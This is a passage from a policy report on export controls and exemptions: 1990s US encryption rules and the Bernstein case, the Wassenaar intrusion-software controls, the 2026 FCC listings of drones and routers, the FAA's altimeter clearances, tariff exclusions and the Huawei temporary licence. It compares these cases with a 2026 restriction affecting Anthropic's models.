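| Who returned first | Everyone | Everyone | Agencies selling seized cryptocurrency |

The courts acted faster, but they could only remove a restriction, not redesign it. The Indian exchanges regained access to banks without having to follow the identity checks or capital rules they had offered to accept. The Tornado Cash ruling reopened the pools to the Ukraine donor and the thieves on the same terms. A regulator can admit the safest group first and observe the results, as South Korea's did, but only if it chooses to start. South Korea's commission published its plan more than seven years after the restriction began,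 and until then companies had no date to prepare for.

None of these routes would have helped Anthropic's customers in June. Even the Indian case took more than 30 times as long as the Fable 5 shutdown, so in a short emergency the people affected depend on exemptions that officials write themselves.

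## Defining the restricted category: encryption and hacking software

Before officials can exempt anyone, they have to define what they are restricting, and software is unusually hard to define. A program that searches a network for weak points is useful to both intruders and the company that owns the network. Copies cost nothing, so a ban on exporting a program achieves little once it has leaked. Most programs also differ in how much they can do rather than being clearly dangerous or harmless, and a limit that seems sensible now may be out of date in a few years because computers have become faster.

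The United States has twice tried to define dangerous software: encryption in the 1990s and hacking tools in the 2010s. Both times, the early definitions restricted people who were protecting computers, and officials took years to exempt them.

### Encryption on the weapons list

For decades US law treated strong encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The government feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American agencies.

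Officials measured the strength of encryption mainly by the length of the key, the secret number that scrambles a message. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. Suppose a computer can try every 40-bit key in one hour. To try every 56-bit key, it would need

2^16 = 65,536 hours

or about seven and a half years. But if computers double in speed every 18 months, a computer built 24 years later could do it in an hour. Key length gives a regulator an exact limit, but the limit needs regular revision.

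Officials approved 40-bit products for export much more readily than stronger ones, so software companies made weak "export-grade" versions for foreigners and kept the strong versions for Americans.

On 30 December 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's control list. President Clinton (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the encryption market's importance to the American economy. Under his memorandum of 15 November 1996, the products would return to the weapons list if a new export law did not allow adequate controls.

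The Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) carried out the move with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), which still required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Mass-market 40-bit software could be exempted after a single review, which could take as little as seven days. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. The bureau checked every six months that each company was keeping its promise.

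The change of department made some things harder for exporters. In comments on the rule, they complained that more agencies now reviewed their applications. They also had to apply for a new licence to add one country to a licence that already covered thirty, whereas the State Department had accepted a letter. In *Encryption Items* (1998), the Bureau of Export Administration agreed to accept letters for some licences.

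### Who was trusted, and why

The bureau widened access in steps.

| Date of rule | Who gained access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | Makers of 56-bit products who promised key recovery | Two years, with a check every six months |
| September 1998 | Banks and other financial institutions in 45 countries, with keys of any length | Business finance and dealings with customers only |
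| December 1998 | Insurers, health bodies, online merchants and foreign subsidiaries of US companies, with keys of any length | Countries and permitted uses varied by group |
| January 2000 | Almost every private user in the world, with keys of any length | No sales to seven states that the US accused of supporting terrorism |

The government chose banks for an early exemption partly because other governments already supervised them. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, officials from five departments drew up the list of 45 countries, and one of their main criteria was whether a country took an active part in laws and treaties against money laundering. A country that supervises its banks can usually make them hand over records, so investigators lose less information when those banks encrypt their messages.

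The same reasoning probably explains the limits on use. Banks and online merchants could exchange encrypted messages with their customers, but the exemptions did not cover messages between two customers. Every exempt conversation therefore included an organisation that kept records. Private individuals had to wait until 2000 to use the restricted encryption with each other.

The bureau also left out some members of the trusted groups. Its December 1998 rule (Federal Register, 1998) excluded foreign makers of drugs and biochemicals from the health exemption, presumably because the same skills can produce chemical or biological weapons. It also excluded foreign military hospitals and online merchants whose business included weapons. The rule also ended the requirement that makers of 56-bit products promise key recovery.

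By 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration had switched from listing the groups it trusted to listing those it did not. Its *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers nearly everywhere after a technical review. If the bureau did not object within 30 days of a complete request, the company could start selling. Selling specialised products to foreign governments still required a licence, but selling them ordinary retail products did not. Programmers who published source code without charging royalties needed no review but had to notify the bureau, which they could do by e-mail. American companies could also share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States, an exemption that Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic lacked.

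#### How much harm the licences prevented

In fiscal year 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration received 1,753 applications for encryption licences and denied 13, or 0.7 percent, according to its *Encryption (Section 742.15)*. The approved sales were worth about $2 billion and the denied ones about $2 million. These figures suggest that most applicants were harmless, but they don't measure how overbroad the controls were, because a company that expected a refusal would not have applied and might have shipped a 40-bit product instead.

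Companies also argued that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. The bureau's own report listed 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 from the United States in 1997, so about 40 percent of known products were foreign. Clinton had already decided that foreign competition did not entitle anyone to an exemption, though the Commerce Secretary could choose to consider it. Under that approach, Anthropic's tests on rival models would not have entitled it to relief.

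The bureau answered that American encryption was generally better, but it admitted that few customers, if any, checked quality before buying. If so, the controls may well have kept a lot of ordinary foreign traffic readable, because most people used whatever came with their software. A terrorist group that cared about secrecy could look for a good foreign product, so the controls were probably least effective against the people who most worried the government.

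#### The Bernstein case

The 1996 rule treated printed and electronic copies of the same program differently. An American could export a printed book of encryption source code without a licence but needed one to send the same code on a disk, even though someone abroad could type the code in from the book.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The government told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued in 1995. A trial judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules violated his rights. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The rule of January 2000 came out before they decided, and the courts never gave a final answer. Bernstein's early victories may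 have encouraged the government to make the generous exemption for published source code, but companies were also pressing it to relax the controls.

### The weak modes that stayed behind

SSL, later renamed TLS, is the system that protects connections to secure websites. Its designers in the 1990s included weak, export-grade encryption modes to comply with the export rules. Nobody needed these modes after 2000, but many server operators around the world kept them switched on for another 15 years, because the usual advice was to support every old mode in case a customer needed it. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) calls that advice actively harmful.

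In March 2015 researchers in Paris announced an attack called FREAK, which worked roughly as follows:

1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection, and an attacker on the network changes the message so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
2. The server still supports that mode and answers with a short key of 512 bits. (Keys of this kind, which computers use to start a connection, have to be much longer than 56 bits to give the same protection.)
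3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the short key, although it never asked for one.
4. An attacker who has broken the key can read or alter what passes between them.

By then, breaking such a key cost about $100. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the exposed websites included those of the White House and the National Security Agency. The NSA was the agency best placed to benefit from weak foreign encryption, but the weak encryption left over from the export rules had made its own public website less secure.

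The Logjam attack, also from 2015, used a similar trick against a different way of agreeing on keys. It relied on a flaw in TLS itself, so it didn't need a browser bug. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 82 percent of the vulnerable popular sites based their keys on the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculations for that number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute.

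The DROWN attack, announced in March 2016, exploited SSLv2, a 1995 version of SSL. In one of SSLv2's export modes, the two computers used a 128-bit key but sent 88 bits of it unprotected, leaving only 40 secret. An attacker could record modern connections and decrypt about one in a thousand of them by using SSLv2 on the same server or on another that shared its key. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues carried out the attack in under eight hours with $440 of rented computing (*DROWN*, 2016).

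The next table gives the share of servers vulnerable to each attack around the time the attack became public. The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who scanned the internet daily. A trusted certificate is a proof of identity that browsers accept.

| Attack | Million most popular sites | Servers with trusted certificates | All secure web servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
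| Logjam | 8.4% | 3.4% | Not given |
| DROWN | 25% | 22% | 33% |

These figures count exposed servers, not successful attacks, and operators repaired some of the servers quickly. Within a week of the FREAK announcement, the exposed share of servers with trusted certificates fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent. Most of the exposed servers seem to have belonged to a few large companies that deliver web pages for others, and those companies switched the weak mode off. Among the most popular sites, the exposed share fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent. Repairs for DROWN were slower. After 25 days, the vulnerable share of servers with trusted certificates had fallen from 22 to 16 percent.

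The export rules were one of several causes. FREAK also depended on browser bugs, SSLv2 had other serious flaws, and operators could have removed the old modes at any time after 2000. But without the rules, the designers would have had no reason to build deliberately weak modes. Adrian argues that FREAK would never have existed if the government had lifted its controls before engineers drafted the next version of SSL, during Bernstein's lawsuit. The later exemptions ended the legal problem but could not remove the weak modes from software that people had already installed.

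The controls were supposed to weaken encryption only for foreigners. But an American website served foreigners and Americans from the same machine, so its American customers were exposed too. Adrian concludes that encryption can't depend on nationality. The June 2026 order had a similar problem because it also depended on nationality.

### Hacking tools and the people who report flaws

Eleven weeks after the FREAK announcement, the US government proposed a rule that could have slowed researchers who find and report such flaws. It concerned "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or run someone else's instructions.

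The proposal came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. In December 2013 the group agreed to control tools that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. The members left intrusion software itself off the list. This was sensible, because a victim who finds such a program may need to send a copy to a security company abroad.

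The word "technology" caused the trouble, because in export law it includes technical information. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's product. To convince the company, she writes a short program that exploits the flaw and a report explaining how the program gets past the defences. Her report could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so she might need a licence before warning the company. She might also need one to show the report to a colleague in Boston who has an Indian passport.

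The European Union adopted the controls in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015). On 20 May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) published a draft of its own version for comment. ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* explains that the draft would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada and sharply limited the usual exemptions.

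Almost 300 comments arrived. The bureau's later summary, in the Federal Register (2021), describes three main objections:

- The definitions covered more than the drafters intended and described the dangerous tools inaccurately.
- Companies would need licences for many legitimate sales that make computers safer.
- The control on technology could cripple legitimate security research.

The same draft covered equipment for large-scale monitoring of internet traffic. That part drew far fewer comments, probably because few researchers handle such equipment, whereas anyone who tests a network for weaknesses may use the same methods as an intruder.

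The problem was in the international text, so instead of just rewriting its own draft, the government went back to the other Wassenaar members and negotiated three changes, which the group published in December 2017. The entry now covered tools for "command and control", a more precise description of software that lets an operator direct a hacked computer. It excluded technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and products that only provide basic software updates.

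#### The American exception

The United States published its rule in October 2021 and added an exemption, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies export the controlled tools without a licence to most countries, but not to places such as Iran and North Korea. Companies still need a licence to export to government customers in many other countries, including China and Russia. They also need one for many private customers in China and Russia, unless the customer belongs to a favoured group such as banks, insurers, civilian health institutions or subsidiaries of American companies. Officials had allowed encryption exports to nearly the same groups in 1998.

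A company can't use the exemption anywhere if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission. This condition separates security testers from intruders better than any description of the code could, because both may run the same program but only the tester has permission.

The bureau expected the rule to have little effect because its scope was so limited. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argues that the exemption would help with only a narrow set of sales, because it depended so heavily on the facts of each one. Both may be partly right. The exemption covers most of the world, but an exporter has to check the country, the customer, the purpose and what it knows about later use. A researcher working alone, without a large software company's lawyers, may not know that she needs to check, although the exclusion for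 reporting vulnerabilities should protect her.

The rule was delayed (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022) and took effect on 7 March 2022.

| Restriction | Exemption | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption rule, December 1996 | Banks in 45 countries, September 1998 | 21 months |
| Encryption rule, December 1996 | Most private users, January 2000 | 3 years |
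| Wassenaar entry, December 2013 | Vulnerability reports and incident response, December 2017 | 4 years |
| Wassenaar entry, December 2013 | US exception in force, March 2022 | 8 years and 3 months |

The wait was longer than the encryption rows show, because the weapons list had restricted encryption long before 1996. The burden on Americans was smaller than the last row suggests, because the 2015 draft never took effect. The bureau asked for comments first, which spared American researchers a rule that might have stopped them from reporting flaws. The EU, however, had adopted the original text more than three years before the group agreed to exclude such reports.

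### Five tests for a draft definition

The mistakes in these rules suggest five questions a drafter can ask about any definition of dangerous software. The questions work best when the drafter applies them to a real example of each activity, such as the Boston researcher's report to the German company.

- **Does it stop repairs?** The 1996 rule let exporters fix defects in 56-bit products that customers had already bought, but not with upgrades that made the encryption stronger. A customer whose main problem was a short key could not get a longer one that way. The recent restriction on foreign routers ran into a similar problem when it blocked software updates.
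- **Does it stop testing and defence?** Exporters of anti-virus software had to wait until September 1998, almost 21 months after the encryption rule, for the bureau to clarify that they did not need a licence.
- **Does it stop people from reporting flaws?** The 2015 draft failed this test most clearly, and the 2017 exclusion is the best existing repair.
- **Does it stop teaching?** The encryption rule required a licence to train foreigners to make encryption products abroad. It did not treat ordinary classroom teaching as a violation, but a company that trained a foreign supplier's engineers had to be careful.
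- **Can the people who must obey it tell who and what it covers?** A limit of 56 bits passes easily, because an engineer can read the key length off the design. A limit based on the nationality of every user fails if the company has no way to check it.

A definition can pass all five tests and still let attackers through, since an intruder can claim to be a security tester. The bureau responded in 2021 by keeping the right to ask for information about anything exported under the exclusion for reporting flaws. Researchers can send their reports at once, and officials can investigate afterwards if something looks wrong. Investigating afterwards is reasonable when a delayed report leaves many computers exposed, but less so when a single misuse could cause a disaster.

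Officials had months to consult on both sets of controls. When a restriction can wait, they should publish the draft before it binds anyone, as the bureau did in 2015. An official with only one afternoon can't collect 300 comments, but she can put the five questions to an outside engineer in less than an hour and borrow wording that others have already negotiated. The export regulations have defined "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" since March 2022, so Lutnick could have used those definitions in his first letter to Anthropic.

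They would have worked better for Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had selected, than for Fable 5. With a public model, a defender and an attacker may type the same request, and the developer often cannot tell whether the user owns the system in question.

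## Choosing who is exempt: drones, routers and aircraft altimeters

When officials can't describe in advance which products in a restricted category are harmless, they have to exempt them afterwards, one applicant at a time. In 2026 the US government exempted some foreign-made drones and home routers this way, and it asked applicants for plans to build factories in the United States. In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, exempted aircraft whose altimeters had passed a test.

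### From named companies to everything made abroad

The FCC's Covered List began as a list of specific high-risk suppliers, such as the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Badgi (2026), in *The FCC Covered List*, describes how it has since expanded to entire categories of foreign-made technology. In comments on the new restrictions, the president of the Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, argued that the FCC's approach to Huawei and ZTE was more targeted and more likely to survive in court.

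The FCC listed drones first. Congress had told it to list two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel, by 23 December 2025 unless a security agency cleared them. The day before the deadline, the FCC listed their products and every other foreign-made drone. It also listed foreign-made parts, including batteries and motors, according to Mondaq's *In unexpected first-of-its-kind action, FCC adds all foreign-produced uncrewed aircraft systems*.

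The first exemptions came 16 days later, on 7 January. They covered drones and parts that were on the Pentagon's list of vetted models or that counted as American under the government's purchasing rules. Toy drones were not exempted until 15 June, although toys are relatively easy to define and the drafters could have exempted them on the first day.

On 23 March 2026 the FCC added consumer routers, after agencies convened by the White House decided that all foreign-made ones posed an unacceptable risk, whatever the company's nationality. The agencies counted design, development, manufacturing and assembly as production, so a router that an American company designs in California and assembles in Vietnam is foreign-made. The category covers almost the whole market, as the title *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made* (Hively, 2026) suggests.

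The restriction applies only to new models. According to the FCC (2026) fact sheet, shops can keep selling any model the FCC had already authorised, and people can keep using the routers they own.

The agencies did not accuse any company by name, but two of the news stories they cited are about TP-Link, a router maker with Chinese origins. One of those stories reported in December 2024 that the government was considering banning TP-Link's products. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes the restrictions as neutral between countries on paper but "widely understood to target technology produced in China".

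### How a company applies

A company that wants to sell a new foreign-made router needs a conditional approval, a time-limited exemption from the Covered List. The FCC (2026) notice of 23 March sets out the procedure:

1. The company e-mails an application to the FCC, with a senior officer's certificate that it is complete and accurate.
2. The Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security reviews the application and can ask for more information.
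3. If the department approves, it informs the FCC, which must exempt the product. The FCC has no discretion at this point, as the law firm Steptoe explains.
4. The company applies to the FCC for the ordinary authorisation that every new model needs.

An approval lasts up to 18 months. The department's decision is final, and only the two departments can change it. A company that lies or knowingly breaks the terms loses its approval and can't apply again.

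Applicants have to supply three kinds of information.

| Subject | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Every owner of 5 percent or more; the nationality and home country of directors and executives; any foreign government's influence or funding |
| Supply chain | Every component and its country of origin; where the software comes from and who updates it; suppliers that the company could not easily replace; why it does not make the router in the United States |
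| American manufacturing | A plan with dates for starting or expanding US production; planned investment over one to five years; current US staff and factories; an official who reports progress every quarter |

### Whether a factory plan measures security

The agencies gave two reasons for the restriction: the United States depends on other countries for an essential product, and hackers use insecure routers to attack Americans. A plan to build factories addresses the first reason, because a country with its own factories would be better off if a war or an export ban cut off Asian suppliers. But 18 months of promises would not help much if the crisis came before the factories were built.

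The link to hacking is weaker. The agencies cited three hacking campaigns, Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, in which intruders used foreign-made routers. But most American homes have foreign-made routers, so hackers who chose routers at random would mostly break into foreign-made ones. To show that foreign manufacture adds to the danger, the agencies would have needed to compare foreign-made routers with similar American-made ones, which hardly exist.

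The Justice Department reported in January 2024 that most of the routers hijacked in the Volt Typhoon case were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Both companies are American. The restriction does nothing about routers already in homes, and Netgear was one of the first two companies to get an approval.

Some of the required information is relevant to security. The company that writes a router's updates can take control of the router, so it matters who that company is and which government can give it orders. A router assembled in Texas is no safer than one assembled in Shenzhen if its software comes from a compromised supplier. But under the published guidance, applicants don't have to provide a security test, a record of past flaws or a commitment to supply updates for a set number of years. The agencies took their definition of a router from the government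 publication *Recommended Cybersecurity Requirements for Consumer-Grade Router Products*, but did not make applicants meet its requirements.

Two later decisions suggest that manufacturing matters more than security. In July the Department of War let drone approvals continue indefinitely if the company keeps to its manufacturing plan and the product passes updated vetting. In August the department exempted foreign-made power inverters, which convert the current from solar panels, if they qualify for a tax credit for domestic production. The FCC (2026) notice quotes the department's reasoning that the president and Congress had already decided to treat these inverters as American. That might be a reason to give them a tax credit, but it has no bearing on whether someone could hack them.

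The law firm Holland & Knight calls the whole system "security-driven industrial policy" (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026, *Tip of the Spear*). That seems accurate. A government may reasonably want more factories, but an approval granted partly because of a factory plan is poor evidence that the product is safe.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, estimates that the FCC's 2026 listings could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the FCC adopts further proposed rules. Its members have an interest in a high figure, but its blog, Project DisCo, makes the more persuasive point that equipment from a close ally does not carry the same risk as equipment from an adversary. The router restriction applies equally to factories in Taiwan and mainland China, and officials can account for the difference in risk only when they decide on approvals.

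### Who has an approval and who is still waiting

By 9 September 2026 the Department of War had approved products from 40 companies: 21 router makers, 18 makers of drones or drone parts, and one robot maker. Homeland Security had approved none. The table is based on the FCC (2026) notice of that date and counts each company in the month of its first approval.

| Month in 2026 | Router makers | Drone makers |
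|---|---|---|
| March | 0 | 4 |
| April | 3 | 1 |
| May | 2 | 5 |
| June | 5 | 5 |
| July | 7 | 2 |
| August | 2 | 1 |
| September (to the 9th) | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21** | **18** |

EnGenius has since received a conditional exemption too, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*. That brings the number of exempt router makers to at least 22.

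The FCC's notices list approvals but no refusals, pending applications or filing dates, so nobody outside the government can calculate an approval rate or an average wait. The approval dates do set an upper limit on each company's wait. Netgear and Adtran received approvals on 14 April, so they waited at most about three weeks. Asus received its approval on 9 September, 170 days after the listing, but it may have applied late.

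TP-Link applied for approval in April, in the same week that Amazon's eero routers won theirs, according to *Amazon Eero and Leo routers gain FCC conditional approval for US sales* (Hill). TP-Link says it has 20 percent of the American retail market for home routers. In September, *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) still called it a "notable holdout". *TP-Link Plans $1 Billion US Factory To Beat Ban* (Leong, 2026) reported that in October, nearly six months after applying, the company was offering to invest $1 billion in American manufacturing in return for an approval.

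The delay may be justified, because TP-Link has to convince the government that it has cut its former ties to Chinese owners, and that takes longer to check than Netgear's ownership. But Shanklin (2026), in *Should you avoid TP-Link routers?*, found little public evidence that its routers are less secure than others. The result so far looks much like the TP-Link ban that the government was considering in 2024, except that officials have not had to publish a case against the company. They also haven't issued a formal refusal, which makes it hard for TP-Link to challenge its exclusion.

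The approvals also differ in breadth. Netgear's first approval covered its main product lines. Calix, which makes routers for internet providers, got approval for one model in May, four more in June and its whole range in late July. The FCC did not explain publicly until 12 May that a company could apply for a whole series at once, according to ABI Research's *Conditional Waivers to U.S. Foreign Router Ban Begin Trickling in*. A company that knew this from the start could file one application instead of three.

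Outsiders know little about what each company promised. Myle reports in *Asus Won't Reveal How It Escaped the US Router Ban* that Asus has not disclosed the terms of its American manufacturing commitment, so competitors can't tell how large a promise is enough, and the public can't check whether Asus keeps its commitment.

### The update problem

The restriction on new routers nearly made existing ones more dangerous by blocking some of their software updates. The FCC authorises a particular design of a device, and the maker can later make certain changes without applying again. These changes can include software updates, but the FCC's rules forbid them for equipment on the Covered List.

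Suppose a family bought a foreign-made router in 2024 and a researcher found a serious flaw in it in April 2026. The maker could write a fix within days, but sending it to the family would mean changing a listed device, so a measure meant to protect the router would have left it open to attack.

The FCC's engineers anticipated this problem because the drone listing had already raised it. They issued a waiver for drones on 21 January, 30 days after that listing, but they issued the router waiver on the first day, in the FCC (2026) notice of 23 March. The router waiver allowed updates until at least 1 March 2027, according to the law firm alert *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Consumer Grade Routers to Covered List*.

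That was less than a year away, and many families keep a router much longer. In May the FCC extended the waiver by 22 months, to at least 1 January 2029, and included more types of update, as PC Perspective's *Routing Confusion, US Now Allowing Foreign Router Updates Until 2029* (2026) reported. Unless the FCC renews the waiver or changes the underlying rule, makers will have to stop updating these routers in 2029, when many will be old enough to resemble those Volt Typhoon hijacked.

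Internet providers needed separate relief because they modify the routers they supply to customers. The FCC gave a one-year waiver to members of two trade associations, NCTA and ACA Connect, according to Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*. Relief depended on membership, which has no connection with security, because the associations had asked for the waiver.

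### Clearing aircraft by testing their altimeters

The FAA faced a similar problem in the winter of 2021, when AT&T and Verizon were about to switch on new 5G mobile networks. A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, and pilots and automatic landing systems rely on it in fog. Altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. The new networks would use 3.7 to 3.98, but an altimeter with poor filters can pick up a strong signal outside its own range and show the wrong height.

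Nobody knew which altimeters had this weakness. On 7 December 2021 the FAA therefore restricted every airliner and helicopter with a radio altimeter. Wherever the FAA warned of 5G interference, pilots could not make the kinds of landing that depend on the instrument. The order let manufacturers and airlines propose another way to meet the safety requirement, and the FAA used this clause to clear aircraft in three steps:

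1. Altimeter makers and aircraft manufacturers supplied data on how strong a 5G signal each altimeter model could tolerate.
2. AT&T and Verizon supplied the location and power of their transmitters.
3. The FAA worked out where the signals would stay below each model's limit, and cleared aircraft with that altimeter to land at those airports.

The FAA announced the first clearances on 16 January 2022, 40 days after its order and three days before the networks went live. It published estimates of how much of the American commercial fleet could land in low visibility at many of the affected airports.

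| Date in 2022 | Share of the fleet cleared | Altimeter models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | 45 percent | 2 |
| 19 January | 62 percent | 5 |
| 20 January | 78 percent | 13 |
| End of January | About 90 percent | More than 13 |

Approving the first two altimeter models cleared almost half the fleet because many types of Boeing and Airbus aircraft use the same altimeters. The FAA tested equipment rather than airlines, so small and large carriers with the same altimeters were cleared at the same time, and neither gained an advantage by hiring lobbyists or promising to build factories.

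An owner whose altimeter failed the test also knew what to do next. Many regional jets had altimeters that were too sensitive, and in June 2022 the FAA set out a plan for airlines to fit filters or replace the instruments. A router maker whose application stalls does not get such a clear instruction.

The FAA's record has weaknesses too. An aviation standards group had warned about the interference in October 2020, so the agency could have collected the data a year earlier. Several foreign airlines cancelled flights to the United States around 19 January because they were unsure whether their Boeing 777s could land safely. The quick clearances also depended on AT&T and Verizon agreeing to delay or limit transmitters near airports, which reduced the danger while the FAA narrowed its restriction.

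The altimeter question was also easier because engineers can measure how much interference an altimeter tolerates, and the phone companies meant no harm. Tests can find careless flaws in a router, but a hostile supplier can build one that passes them and install malicious software a year later. Tests can't establish what the supplier will do in a war, so officials have to judge the company for that part of the risk.

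### What happens when officials decide thousands of cases

Tariffs provide the best evidence on how officials use this kind of judgement, because officials have made far more decisions about tariff exemptions than about drones or routers. In 2018 the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, citing national security, and on a wide range of Chinese goods. It then let companies apply to have particular products excluded.

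*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by the economists Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas, examines 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies for exclusions from the US tariffs on Chinese goods. The government approved 1,022 of them, about one in seven. After adjusting for other differences between companies, the economists found that those that had given more to Republican politicians were more likely to win an exclusion, while those that had given more to Democrats were less likely to.

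Companies that make political donations may also be larger, better advised and better at filling in forms, which could explain why donors to one party did well but not easily why donors to the other did badly. Much of the giving came before the tariffs, so most companies were probably not buying a specific exclusion. The pattern fits an administration that rewarded its friends and penalised its opponents, which is how the economists interpret it. They did not observe the officials' reasoning, so they can't show which decisions politics changed.

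Government auditors found that the trade office had not fully documented its procedures for deciding requests for exclusion from the tariffs on Chinese goods, which would make such favouritism easy. In *U.S.-China Trade* (2021), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 53,000 requests. The trade office denied 87 percent of them, most often because the company had not shown that the tariff would cause severe economic harm.

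The same auditors reported in *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020) that companies had filed more than 106,000 exemption requests in under two years. The Commerce Department rejected over 19,000 before considering them because the forms were incomplete or wrong, and it missed its own deadlines in about three-quarters of cases. A department that expects a few thousand applications and gets 100,000 will be slow even if every official is honest. The delay hurts small companies most because they have less money to cover the tariff while they wait.

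In October 2019, the Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, issued an alert about possible improper influence. Officials had discussed exemption requests with interested companies without keeping a record, and had run what amounted to an unofficial appeals process. The inspector general did not prove corruption, but without records the department couldn't show that its decisions were fair.

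This evidence applies only loosely to routers. Security officials may be more careful than trade officials, because a wrongly approved router could expose homes to attack, while a tariff exclusion saves a company money. Twenty-two approved router makers are also too few for a statistical study. Fotak and colleagues could study tariff exclusions because the government published the applications and the decisions, including the refusals. For routers it publishes only the approvals, so researchers would have no way to find out whether political donations mattered. They also could not find out for the institutions that Lutnick approved for Mythos 5, because the list of those institutions, Annex A, is unpublished.

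### The case for secret judgement

Defenders of case-by-case decisions can reply that the most important evidence is often secret. An intelligence agency may know that a company's director works for a foreign spy service, or that a supplier has agreed to hide a flaw in its chips. A published test can't include such evidence without exposing the source. Adversaries can also read a published test and prepare for it. For example, a company can satisfy an ownership rule by putting its shares in the name of someone it trusts, but an official with intelligence reports may know who really controls them.

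This is a strong argument for letting officials refuse a company that passes every published test, but a much weaker one for having no published test. The FAA's method would catch any manufacturer's router if its security was poor, and officials could then reserve secret evidence for the few suppliers that give them a specific reason to worry. Under the present system, a company with an excellent security record and no foreign ties cannot prove that it qualifies.

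The government could keep its evidence secret and still publish how many companies have applied for exemptions, how long each has waited and how many it has refused. It could also publish the companies' manufacturing commitments, perhaps with commercial details removed, since these are not intelligence.

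## How temporary restrictions end and what remains

A router approval lasts up to 18 months, but the router restriction has no end date. In 2019, the US government likewise set an end date for the exemption from its Huawei restriction but not for the restriction itself.

### The Huawei licence

On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that officials consider a risk to American security or foreign policy. Anyone sending these companies goods, software or technology covered by the export regulations now needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Davis Wright Tremaine's *BIS Issues Temporary General License* (2019) reports that the listing immediately led Google to cut back its sales to Huawei, lowered the share prices of many American suppliers, and left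 telecommunications companies unsure how to keep their networks running.

Four days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Temporary General License* (2019), which allowed four activities for about 90 days. The table shows what happened to each one until the licence expired.

| Activity | From 20 May 2019 | From 19 August 2019 | After 13 August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining existing networks | Allowed | Allowed, but not updates that add functions | Licence needed |
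| Supporting existing devices | Handsets | Phones, tablets, smart watches and home network equipment | Licence needed |
| Telling Huawei about security flaws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Developing 5G standards with Huawei | Allowed | Permission removed | Low-level technology only, under a separate rule |

The first version showed signs of haste. It gave the end date as 19 August in most places and 14 August in one, and it did not define "handsets", so companies had to ask what the word covered. The August renewal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's second *Temporary General License* (2019), replaced the word with a defined term. Exporters had at first certified for themselves that a shipment qualified, but the renewal required them to get that certificate from Huawei. Huawei knew best how it would use the equipment, but officials distrusted it.

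The bureau extended the licence five times, in August and November 2019 and in February, March and May 2020. The last extension, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2020), moved the end date to 13 August 2020. The licence was originally for 90 days and lasted 451, but network operators could never count on it for more than about three months at a time.

Short exemption periods can be useful because they give operators time to replace distrusted equipment while keeping them under pressure to do it. Repeated extensions weaken that pressure. An operator that bought new equipment in the summer of 2019 got no advantage over one that waited another year.

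The bureau did not extend the temporary licence past its sixth deadline. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Confirms Expiration of Temporary General License for Huawei Transactions* (2020) explains that the bureau replaced it with a more limited permanent permission. According to Mayer Brown's *Tightening the Screws* (2020), this permission covers cybersecurity research and the reporting of vulnerabilities. In the same rule, the bureau added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list. An American company could still tell Huawei about a flaw, but it might need a licence to send software to fix it.

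### Five years to repair the damage to standards work

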